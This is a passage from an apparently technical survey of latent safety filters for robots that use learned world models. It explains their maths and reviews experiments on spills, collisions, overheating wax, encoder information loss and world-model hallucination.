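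Each rollout has to start from a real image, because a random list of numbers might not correspond to any possible scene. In the car test below, rollouts also stop after 25 steps, because later predictions may drift so far from the recordings that V would be learning from impossible situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes this spread of errors from the world model into the value function as the particular weakness of latent safety filters.

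The filter can account for failures more than 25 steps away, even though each rollout stops after 25 steps, because the estimate of V at the end of a rollout covers everything that could happen afterwards. If a certain tilt of the bag leads to a spill in one rollout, V falls for that tilt, and a later rollout that ends there lowers V for the states leading up to it.

At run time the filter uses the same switching rule as for the braking car, with the world model predicting z′. It accepts the proposed action if V(z′) is above a threshold ε, which would be zero if V were exact. Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm, to allow for errors and delays.

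*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter computed on latent states can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. A hot pan may look exactly like a cold one, and if the encoder maps both to the same latent state, the value function gives them the same value.

### A simulated car and three blocks

Nakamura and colleagues first tested how much a filter loses by using images on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can go straight or turn left or right to avoid a round obstacle. The filter receives the car's heading and a 128-by-128-pixel image. They trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random driving. For comparison, they trained a second filter the same way but gave it the car's true position, the true dynamics and the true distance to the obstacle.

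Measured against an exact grid solution, the image-based filter had an F1 score of 0.984 and the filter given the true state had 0.987, where F1 measures classification accuracy and 1 is perfect. The image-based filter classified fewer unsafe states as safe (about 1.4% against 5%) but rejected more safe states (2.7% against 1%). From 250 starting positions where a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the image-based fallback policy avoided it in 240 and the one given the true state in 246.

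These results depend on a world model trained on recordings of every kind of driving. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter treated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. That error is on the side of caution, but missing data could just as well lead the filter to treat a dangerous state as safe.

In a second simulation, the failure is harder to express as a distance. A robot arm has to pick up a green block that stands between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but it must not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected nothing until step 28, when the red blocks were lying on the table. The value function, computed by applying the Bellman equation to the classifier's output, was already negative at step 14, when the blocks had only begun to tip.

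The task policy in this test had learned to lift the green block with a penalty for toppling the others, and it still toppled them in 36% of runs. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, an earlier method that learns the risk of a violation instead of a safety margin. Both filters used the same world model and the same failure classifier. SQRL's risk critic R satisfies

R(z, a) = c + (1 − c) γ R(z′, a′)

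where c is 1 if a violation has just occurred and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the next action of a policy that tries to minimise the risk. R is roughly the chance of an eventual violation. The filter refuses an action if R is above a limit that an engineer has to choose. The table gives the results of 50 runs with each filter.

| Filter | Green block lifted safely | Red block toppled | Task not finished |
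|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's risk limit barely improved safety and stopped most of the lifts. The latent filter was safer than either version and finished every lift it kept safe. But the difference between 36% and 20% is only 18 topplings against 10, so some of it could be luck. Nakamura and colleagues argue that their method is also less sensitive to its settings, but this comparison doesn't show that because it included two limits for SQRL and only one threshold for the latent filter.

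### The bag of sweets

On the real arm, the filter had to keep any Skittles from falling out of an open bag. Two cameras supplied the images, one on the arm's wrist and one facing the table. The world model, DINO-WM, uses an encoder already trained on a large collection of ordinary images, so only the transition model had to learn from the 1,300 recordings.

A person controlled the arm first. When the person grabbed the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, which would have emptied it, the filter overrode the movement. When the person instead slid the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the arm. It did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by the open end. A filter that had merely associated the closed end with danger would have blocked the sliding too.

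For a more controlled test, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained an unsafe task policy on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those spills lost a single sweet each, and the fourth lost 24% of the contents. They also trained a good policy on careful lifts. It lost one sweet in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 with it, so the filter did not hinder it.

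Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, but the spills also became much smaller, which is harder to explain by chance. On their project page, Nakamura and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to what the cameras could not show. The robot cannot see where the sweets are inside the bag, so the filter sometimes lets one or two fall. It allowed a worse spill when the bag's opening was out of view of both cameras.

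They then tested the filter with new bags. For each one, the arm replayed a recorded lift known to cause a spill, and the filter had to stop it. Training had used only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. The filter still prevented a spill with green bags, purple bags, and a black cloth on the table. It failed with both classic and peanut M&M's, although with the classic bag it had started to intervene before the first sweet fell.

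Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the two halves of the world model generalised differently. The encoder had been trained on so many images that it gave bags of different colours similar latent states. This is harmless if the bags behave alike, but an M&M's bag is stiffer and more papery than a Skittles bag, and its contents differ in weight. The transition model had been trained only on the movement of Skittles bags, so it probably predicted that the M&M's bag would move like one. The filter had no way to detect that the situation was unfamiliar.

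### Replacing the hard switch

The latent safety filter either leaves an action alone or replaces it completely. Its fallback policy steers as far from failure as possible and ignores the task. When the task policy starts to lift the bag badly, the fallback may push the bag back down. The task policy then repeats the lift, and this cycle can continue without the robot ever picking up the bag. The robot needs a small correction, such as sliding the bag while it finds a better grip.

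Control barrier functions make corrections of this kind, and a safety value function can serve as one. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

V(z′) ≥ α V(z)

where α is now a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.85, the robot may give up at most 15% of its safety margin in one step. Corrections therefore start earlier and more gently than with the hard switch, as they did for the braking car.

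The latent filter's value function is unsuitable for this. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. First, the failure classifier learns only to separate safe frames from failed ones, so it tends to give all safe frames about the same high score. Suppose ℓ for the braking car were 1 anywhere outside the obstacle and −1 inside it. Without a discount, V would be 1 wherever the car could still stop and −1 everywhere else. The car would have the same score at 41 m as at 400 m, so the barrier condition could not respond until it was too late to stop.

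They prove a bound that links the two functions. If ℓ changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, and the dynamics multiply any difference between two states by at most K in one step, then V changes by at most

L × max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γK) }

provided that γK is less than 1. A smoother ℓ therefore guarantees a smoother V. The condition is demanding, however. With the discount of 0.995 that they use on the robot, K has to be below about 1.005, so small differences must hardly grow at all. When a gripper touches something, a tiny difference in position can decide whether it grips or misses. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in a latent space and treat the result as a motivation for smoothing ℓ.

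A gradient penalty, a technique borrowed from image generation, smooths the classifier's score ℓ. During training, it penalises the classifier if the score changes too steeply at points chosen on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one. This needs no new labels. In a simulated driving test, the largest change in ℓ from one step to the next fell from 1.2 to 0.17, while the classifier stayed as accurate.

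The second reason is that V learns almost entirely from the fallback policy's actions. The fallback policy might never grasp the bag, so training gives V little evidence about what happens when the task policy does. Letting the task policy choose the actions in half of the imagined rollouts fixes this, but it makes the filter less attractive, because training now requires the task policy and assumes that it will not change.

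For a robot arm, there is no simple formula for the closest permitted action, so the filter tries thousands of candidates and keeps the best. Running the world model on each would be far too slow, and even 50 candidates exhausted the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues instead use a network that scores a latent state and an action together, without predicting the next latent state, and checks 7,600 candidates in about 10 ms.

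In the driving simulation, the new filter prevented every collision in 100 runs, while the unfiltered policy stayed safe in 41. The filter's corrections averaged 1.1 in size, 45% smaller than the 2.0 of a hard switch that used the same value function. That comparison overstates the improvement somewhat, because smoothing ℓ had made the hard switch worse. The original hard switch, with the unsmoothed classifier, averaged 1.5 and kept 97 of the 100 runs safe.

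The evidence from the experiment with the bag of sweets is stronger. The researchers trained a task policy on a mix of safe and unsafe grasps, then ran each filter 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Hard switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
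| Barrier filter with smoothing | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the hard switch, every run that would have spilled stalled instead, and the number of successful lifts did not rise. With the smoothed barrier filter, most of those runs succeeded. The success rate was 100% from the position where the task policy always spilled, but only 40% from a position where the policy wavered between two grasps. In the second case, the filter's corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that were not in the policy's training data, and the policy could not continue the task.

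### A barrier function for motion planning

Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, had the same problem with classifiers in a different setting. Their latent state uses seven numbers to encode a robot arm's joint angles and gripper position, with no images. The planner starts from the latent state for the arm's current position and moves it step by step towards one that places the gripper at the target. An earlier version used a collision classifier to push the path away from obstacles. The classifier gave almost no signal far from an obstacle and a very strong one close to it, so the planner got stuck.

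Ravula and Ramesh train a barrier function B in place of the classifier. They want it to be at least 1 for safe states and at most −1 for collisions, and to shrink only gradually along the planner's own steps. If a step breaks the barrier condition, the planner corrects the new latent state z to

z + κ∇B(z), with κ = (B_target − B(z)) / ‖∇B(z)‖²

The gradient ∇B(z) points in the direction of fastest increase in B, and B_target is the lowest value that the condition allows. If B were linear, moving along the gradient until B reaches B_target would be the shortest move that restores the condition. A separate geometric simulator then checks the finished path for collisions, so this check does not rely on the learned barrier.

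With one fixed obstacle, the planner reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of 500 tests, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 versions of the classifier. The balance between caution and progress depended on how fast B was allowed to shrink. When B could not shrink at all, the planner corrected 91% of its steps and reached the target, with or without a collision, in only 56% of tests. When B only had to stay at zero or above, the planner reached the target in 99% of tests but collided in about 42%. The best result came from letting B shrink by up to 20% per step.

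A barrier that handled four obstacle positions did even better, with a success rate of 83.8%. But in the most general test, where obstacles had random sizes and positions, the rate fell to 33.0%. This was much worse than the original classifier-based planner the barrier was meant to replace, which achieved 70.5% under matching conditions.

Ravula and Ramesh blame the training data. The barrier was trained on paths planned without regard to obstacles, but in use it evaluates paths it has already corrected. On average, B was already negative before a correction, which means the planner was often inside the region the barrier should have kept it out of. The barrier condition helps little there, because if B is −1 and may change by 20%, the condition requires only −0.8 at the next step, which is still a collision. Ravula and Ramesh propose generating new training paths with the corrected planner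 and repeating the process.

### A walking robot with a camera and a laser scanner

A walking robot's view changes as it moves, whereas a robot arm bolted to a table always sees roughly the same scene. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) tests a latent filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall that has to walk past a plastic bin. The filter checks the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate rather than controlling its 29 joints, and a separate controller works out the steps. The paper compares filters that use a camera, a LiDAR scanner (which measures distances with a laser), or both.

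Li first trained all the filters in a simulated copy of the laboratory, then tested them on the real robot with ten arrangements of start, goal and bin in which the robot would walk straight into the bin without a filter. Li then trained the filters further on 157 real trajectories, recorded by steering the robot with a remote control, and repeated the tests. Each cell in the table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, followed by the share in which it collided.

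| Filter input | Simulation | Real robot, first test | Real robot, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% / 49% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Camera | 72% / 30% | 20% / 80% | 40% / 50% |
| LiDAR | 79% / 20% | 50% / 30% | 70% / 10% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 79% / 18% | 60% / 20% | 80% / 10% |

(The first cell adds up to more than 100%, which should be impossible under Li's definition of success, so at least one of those figures must be slightly off.)

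The camera filter's performance fell the most between simulation and reality. Its collision rate rose from 30% to 80%, and after further training the robot still hit the bin in half its runs. Adding LiDAR helped far more, as expected when collision is the only danger, because LiDAR measures distance directly. The camera filter has to infer distance from images that look different in the real laboratory. LiDAR might be much less useful for a danger such as a spill.

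Li defined failure as coming within 1 m of an obstacle, and even the best filter did not enforce the rule it was trained on. After the further training, the robot with both sensors came within 0.68 m of the centre of the bin on average, so it usually entered the failure set. It avoided most collisions because the 1 m limit left a large margin for error. Each filter had ten runs, so each run counts for ten percentage points, and the one-run difference between LiDAR alone and both sensors could easily be chance.

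Li also tested every filter with and without a world model. On the real robot, the world model never changed the success or collision rate by more than one run in ten. The effect was small because the world model predicted only the next latent state, and the filters without it used a network that already scored the current latent state and the proposed speeds together.

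## What the encoder keeps and what the filter cannot see

A latent safety filter makes the same decision about the same action in any two situations that share a latent state, such as a hot pan and a cold one that look alike. If the action is safe in one and hazardous in the other, the filter must be wrong about one of them. A better value function would not fix this, and moving the threshold only changes which mistake the filter makes. A threshold that keeps the miss rate low makes the filter refuse the action in both situations.

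Two situations can share a latent state because the sensor recorded no difference between them. An opaque bottle, for example, looks the same to a camera whether it is full or empty. In other cases the images differ, but the encoder drops the difference. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that a second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but only if the images contain it.

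A history of observations sometimes provides information that a single observation lacks, just as two camera frames show the speed of the braking car. But Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give an example where no amount of history helps. They simulate a cart that balances a pole, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. In two runs the latent states are identical throughout, yet the carts leave opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 s and the other after 9.0 s. No monitor that relies only on the latent states and actions could distinguish the runs.

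### A pan of wax and an opaque bottle

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied what happens when the sensor misses something important. In classical control, an engineer lists temperature among the state variables, so the robot can track the uncertainty in its temperature estimate even without a thermometer. A world model trained only on colour images may have nothing in its latent state that represents temperature, in which case it can't track that uncertainty.

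They distinguish two kinds of gap. In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not reveal whether the robot is currently violating the safety constraint. In a *prediction gap*, the failure is obvious once it happens, but the observations are not enough to predict it. The bag of sweets is an example of a prediction gap, because the cameras clearly show a spill but not where the sweets were in the bag beforehand.

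Kim and colleagues created an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C. The task policy left the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it in time. They recorded 180 trajectories in which a person moved the pan up and down, and trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images. The infrared camera, which measures heat directly, also supplied the failure labels. They trained a latent safety filter in each model and ran each filter 20 times. The filter with infrared always lifted the pan before the wax overheated, while the colour-only filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials.

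The colour-only filter intervened, often well before the limit, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. A test of the world model suggests why. The colour-only model predicted that the wax would overheat even when given a recorded sequence of actions that lifted the pan to safety. If the model predicts the same danger whether the policy lifts the pan or leaves it, training will not teach the policy to lift it.

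In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle starts in a hot region and has to leave before it overheats. The colour images show overheating only after the vehicle leaves. With infrared images, the fallback policy learned to accelerate out of the region. Without them, it learned to stop inside, where the vehicle overheats but the images never show it.

In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training trajectories and contained rice in the rest, and a trial counted as a failure if more than five grains visibly spilled. One world model received only colour images, and the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper. Here Kim and colleagues used model-predictive shielding, in which the task policy proposed 16 steps at a time (an action chunk), the world model predicted what would follow, and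 the filter used the highest failure probability in that prediction.

In the first test, the robot poured from a filled bottle 50 times with the filter off. For over half of the action chunks that caused a spill, the colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. The model with the touch sensor made that mistake only once.

### Measuring how much an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for estimation gaps based on mutual information. Let Y be the safety label of a situation, safe or unsafe, and X the observation. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the observation, and H(Y | X) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

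I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Dividing it by H(Y) gives a score between 0, when the observation reveals nothing about safety, and 1, when it settles the question.

Nobody can calculate H(Y | X) exactly for images, so Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and use its cross-entropy instead. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Its expected value is at least H(Y | X), so the resulting score is a lower bound. A low score could mean that the image lacks the information or that a linear classifier cannot extract it.

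Accuracy would be a misleading measure because failures are usually rare. Suppose 10% of situations are unsafe, which makes H(Y) about 0.47 bits. A classifier that ignores the image and always reports a 10% chance of failure also has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so its mutual-information score is 0. If it had to choose a label, though, it would always choose "safe" and be right 90% of the time. In the wax task, colour images look nearly as good as infrared when judged by accuracy (87% and 97%), but their mutual-information scores were 0.221 and 0.801.

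In the rice task, colour images scored 0.962, because spilled rice is easy to see. The measure concerns only the present, so it can't detect a prediction gap. To test for prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues give the world model three frames of history and a recorded series of actions, have it predict 16 steps ahead, and check whether it correctly predicts failure.

Even this test can miss the problem. Over all samples, the rice model with the touch sensor had an F1 score of 0.991 and the colour-only model had 0.988, because most outcomes are easy to predict. The difference showed up only when the two models disagreed, and in those samples the model with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time.

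Both diagnostics work best when someone already suspects what is missing. The wax labels came from the infrared camera, and finding the samples on which the rice models disagreed required a second model with the extra sensor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gaps will be harder to identify in environments more complex than their two kitchen tasks.

### Two remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give the robot the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues looked for a remedy for robots that have only a colour camera once deployed but may have more sensors during training.

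To address the estimation gap, they trained a third world model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image, which it can do well only by learning how actions affect temperature. Its mutual-information score was still low, at 0.15, because the extra training adds nothing to what a colour image contains. But it predicted failure better than the ordinary colour-only model, with an F1 score of 0.943 compared with 0.899. The model that receives infrared scored 0.986. The third model's fallback policy lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

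The filter that had infrared only during training learned how to intervene, but not when. Assuming infrared brightness rises linearly with temperature, the filter that also received infrared at runtime intervened at about 71°C on average, just below the limit. The training-only filter intervened at about 67°C, and its intervention temperature varied almost three times as much between trials. Lifting early did no harm in this experiment because the task policy never did anything useful with the hot wax, but a robot that was supposed to melt the wax would often have stopped too soon.

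*PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) applies the same principle to agents that learn by trial and error. The agent gets extra information only during training, and its safety and performance improve.

To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and used conformal calibration. With 50 recorded spills and a target miss rate of 12%, this sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest predicted spill probability. The filter with the touch sensor refused any action chunk with a predicted spill probability of 24% or more. The colour-only model had predicted such low probabilities for real spills that its threshold had to be 2%. They then ran each filter 50 times with a filled bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

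| Filter | Poured from a filled bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target, but calibration made the colour-only filter safe mainly by making it refuse most pours, including 82% of harmless ones. A filter with random danger scores would refuse about 88% of harmless pours at the same target, and 50 trials are too few to show that the colour-only filter is better.

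Calibrating the colour-only filter would also have helped little in the wax task. A different threshold could have made it intervene earlier, but its fallback policy would still have left the pan on the hotplate.

### Why an encoder drops what the camera shows

An encoder can drop information about a hazard because its training objective seldom includes safety. A world model that learns by reconstructing images is trained to minimize the total error over all pixels. An obstacle of 5 by 5 pixels fills 0.15% of a 128-by-128 image, so leaving it out adds very little to that error. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that such models perform much worse when the relevant objects fill only a small part of the image, or when the scene is cluttered.

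Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models*, found that world models which predict latent states without reconstructing images, including DINO-WM, are sensitive to background changes irrelevant to the task. These models can also lose important information.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) that a model can reach the lowest possible training loss while its encoder discards every *unstable mode*. An unstable mode is a part of the system's motion, such as the tilt of a balanced pole, in which small errors grow unless the controller corrects them.

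A system with two variables, u and s, shows how this can happen. Each action a changes u to 2u + a and s to s/2 + a. Suppose the encoder keeps only s. The model can then predict the next latent state perfectly, because it depends only on the current s and the action. Training usually includes a second term that stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent state, by penalizing latent states that don't follow a bell curve. If s, suitably scaled, has that distribution in the training data, this term is also at its minimum. But the latent state contains no information about u. With no action to correct it, an error of 0.01 in u grows to more than 10 in ten steps, while the model's prediction error stays at zero.

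The proof shows that training can end this way, not that it usually does. In a simulated task with a pole on a cart, Toso and colleagues trained world models on images and the robot's own measurements. They calculated a linear controller from each model's behaviour near the upright position. With standard training, the controller failed to keep the pole up in any of ten trials, but planners that searched through the same models' predictions succeeded in at least nine of ten. The standard models must therefore have kept some information about the pole, even though their behaviour near the upright position was too inaccurate for a linear controller.

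Their remedy adds a training task in which another network must reconstruct the actions in a short sequence from the latent states at its start and end. If it does so exactly in a linear system, the encoder must have kept every direction in which the actions can move the state during that time. With this task added, the linear controller's success rate on the pole rose from 0% to 100%. In a simulated walking task, a planner moved the robot 9.15 m on average with the new model, compared with less than 1 m with the standard models and 14.43 m with the true simulator.

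The guarantee covers only what the actions can change. This leaves out much of what a safety filter needs to detect, such as walls, which a robot can crash into but not move. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends testing directly whether the internal state retains information about hazards, because better average predictions do not necessarily make a controller safer.

### Counting the safe actions a filter has to give up

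*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, from November 2026, offers a way to measure how much caution an encoder forces on a filter. It uses recorded transitions, each made up of a situation, an action, and a label for whether the result was safe. Latent states are continuous, so two transitions almost never share exactly the same latent state. The method therefore groups transitions with similar latent states and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

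Suppose the data contain 80 safe transitions, and 30 of them are in cells that also contain a hazard. The overlap is 30/80, or 37.5%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and refuses every recorded hazard must also refuse those 30 safe transitions. It can accept the other 50, so its lowest possible false refusal rate on these data is 37.5%.

The overlap figure depends on cell size. A single cell covering all the data would give 100% overlap if the data contained even one hazard. Cells small enough to hold one transition each would give zero overlap for almost any encoder. The figure is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it does not limit a filter that can make different decisions within a cell.

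The paper uses it to compare three existing designs. The first trains a classifier on the latent states of an unchanged world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and uses the safety labels to train a separate encoder for the filter. In all three, the same planner proposes the actions.

In the test, the planner steers a ball to a goal in a simulated U-shaped maze, with a block at a random position in each episode. The encoders receive two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. A hazard is any action that brings the ball into contact with a wall or the block, immediately or while it brakes. Each filter is calibrated to a miss rate of 2%.

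| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. With it, the planner reached 72% of its goals, the same as without a filter. Without a filter, 37% of episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The separate encoder reduced these to 6% and 1%. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts, but mostly because they stopped the ball before it moved far.

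The column for block hazards shows that a conformally calibrated filter can meet its target for the overall miss rate and still miss many hazards of one type. All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the first missed 15% of those caused by the block. The walls never move, so the filter can avoid them using the ball's position alone, and its low miss rate on wall hazards hid that it did not account for the block.

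A further test confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The separate encoder's filter got both decisions right in 86% of pairs. The images showed the block, but the world model's encoder had dropped it.

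That encoder had been trained to reconstruct actions, as Toso and colleagues recommend. This probably explains the result, because the ball's movement usually shows which way the planner pushed it, while a block that never moves adds almost no information about the push. It is less clear why adding safety labels to the world model's training helped so little. The paper reports only one training run of that design, with one weight on the labels, so a different weight might work better.

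The filters also differed in how easily a classifier could use their inputs. A filter given the block's exact position by the simulator had all the information it needed, but it still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. At a target miss rate of 20%, the three designs refused about the same share of safe actions. All these results come from one simulated maze and one kind of world model, and the filters were calibrated on random actions instead of those a planner would choose.

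### Starting from a pre-trained vision model

Training a separate encoder takes many labelled images, but one already trained on a large collection of ordinary images might need fewer. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five such encoders with ones trained from scratch. They either froze each pre-trained encoder, so that training the filter did not change it, or fine-tuned it during that training.

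They tested the filters in three simulated tasks. In the first, a humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. In the second, a car seen from above avoids two obstacles. In the third, a robot uses its own camera to drive past hazardous areas to a goal. The best encoder overall was a version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole image in one short list of numbers. The table gives the average number of time steps per episode spent in the failure set, followed by the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task.

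| Filter | Apple and bowl | Car seen from above | Drive to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.98 / 36% | 8.18 / 98% | 61.06 / 100% |
| Encoder trained from scratch | 2.82 / 2% | 5.96 / 98% | 36.04 / 28% |
| DINOv2 summary, frozen | 1.28 / 34% | 4.96 / 98% | 48.62 / 44% |
| DINOv2 summary, fine-tuned | 0.42 / 44% | 0.60 / 98% | 30.68 / 26% |

Fine-tuning the encoder reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the task with the car seen from above, filters using four of the five frozen pre-trained encoders led to more violations than having no filter. Fine-tuning did not solve the third task, where the best version of DINOv2 halved the violations but the robot reached its goal in only 26% of episodes.

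Fine-tuning the encoder changes the meaning of the numbers in the latent state, so a world model trained with the old encoder no longer works. Tabbara and colleagues needed one to two days to train each world model. With the fine-tuned encoders, they replaced the world model's predictions with a network that scores the current latent state and the proposed action together. This works only if the current observation contains everything the filter needs, including speeds. In their tasks, either the robot's own sensors supplied the speeds or the car drove at a constant speed.

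An encoder that makes failures easier to recognise does not necessarily make them easier to avoid. DINOv2 can also describe an image patch by patch, in a list of about 75,000 numbers. In the apple task, the failure classifier's correlation with the true failure labels was at least 0.6 with this list, compared with about 0.45 with the summary. But the fine-tuned filter had 4.62 violations per episode with the list, eleven times as many as with the summary. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the amount of irrelevant detail in the list makes the value function harder to learn.

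No single pre-trained encoder suits every purpose. When Toso and colleagues tried to balance the pole using frozen encoders, none of their six versions with DINOv2 produced a linear controller that worked. With another pre-trained encoder, iBOT, and their action-reconstruction training, the controller succeeded in every trial.

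## When the world model predicts wrongly

A filter can fail even when the latent state contains everything it needs, because its decision depends on the world model's prediction of the next latent state, which can be wrong. A wrong prediction is probably why the latent safety filter failed with the M&M's bags.

### Growing errors and imaginary escapes

Errors accumulate when a world model predicts several steps ahead. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L. After H steps, the total error is at most

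ε (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that small errors can grow very quickly over long predictions unless the dynamics shrink them. With a single-step error ε of 0.01 and L at 1.1, the error bound after 25 steps is 0.98, about a hundred times ε. With L at 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1.

Some models stay well below such a bound. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models and found that one model's error started low but grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three grew much less. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a model is good enough for a filter.

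Training a value function on the predictions can also amplify the model's errors, because the safety Bellman equation uses the action with the highest predicted value, which may be the action the model is most wrong about. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, all of which lead to a spill, and for each action the model has an independent 10% chance of wrongly predicting no spill. The chance that at least one action looks safe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. When this happens, the value function rates the situation as safe, and the fallback policy learns to choose an action that leads to a spill.

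The same thing happens when agents learn or plan in a world model to earn rewards. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports that none of the known remedies eliminates it. As one remedy, *WoVR* (2026) starts some imagined rollouts close to the critical moments of a task, so that fewer errors accumulate before the robot reaches them.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training recordings. Given a series of actions that would drive the car into that region, the world model predicted that the car would enter and then teleport to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would treat the region as a way to reach safety.

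### Where world models hallucinate

Predictions like this are called hallucinations because they look plausible but differ from what would happen. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks and compared its predictions with what happened in the simulators.

Some hallucinations began in the encoder. When given an unfamiliar maze, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In other cases, the model predicted much the same future whatever action the agent took, so a filter could not use it to compare braking with accelerating. Long rollouts could also contain impossible events, such as a ball in *Pong* that teleported back into play after a point.

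Hansen and Wang argue that all of these come from gaps in the training data, and propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra training:

- They turn the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how much the latent state has changed.
- The model makes each prediction by refining random noise in several steps, so they measure how much the prediction is still changing in the later steps.
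- They repeat the prediction with different noise and measure how far the results spread.

On 9,000 held-out sequences, all three signals were higher when the predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude.

The training data were very uneven, with 26% of the frames coming from the 20 largest tasks and 0.7% from the 20 smallest. Training on all tasks equally improved the predictions by an average of 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image quality. Hansen and Wang also tried ten new tasks, where a planner using the model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained the model further on 50 recordings per task, made by steering the agent towards situations where the first warning signal was high. This raised the score to 0.325, compared with 0.362 for recordings of human or expert play. With 50 recordings of random actions, the score was 0.228, lower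 than with no further training.

"Preventable" in the title somewhat overstates the result, because the experiments were all in simulation and did not include a safety filter. The method also collects data by sending the agent where the model's predictions are worst, which could be dangerous for a real robot.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues developed, adds unfamiliar predictions to the failure set, alongside known failures such as collisions. To measure how unfamiliar a prediction is, they train an *ensemble* of five small networks (ten for the car). The networks start from different random values, and each learns from the same recordings to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Their predictions become similar where there are plenty of data, but can differ where there are none.

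Each network outputs a bell curve, with a mean and a spread. The spread allows for outcomes that are random even when the data are plentiful, such as the exact way a block tips. The uncertainty score u is

u = H(average of the bell curves) − average of H(each bell curve)

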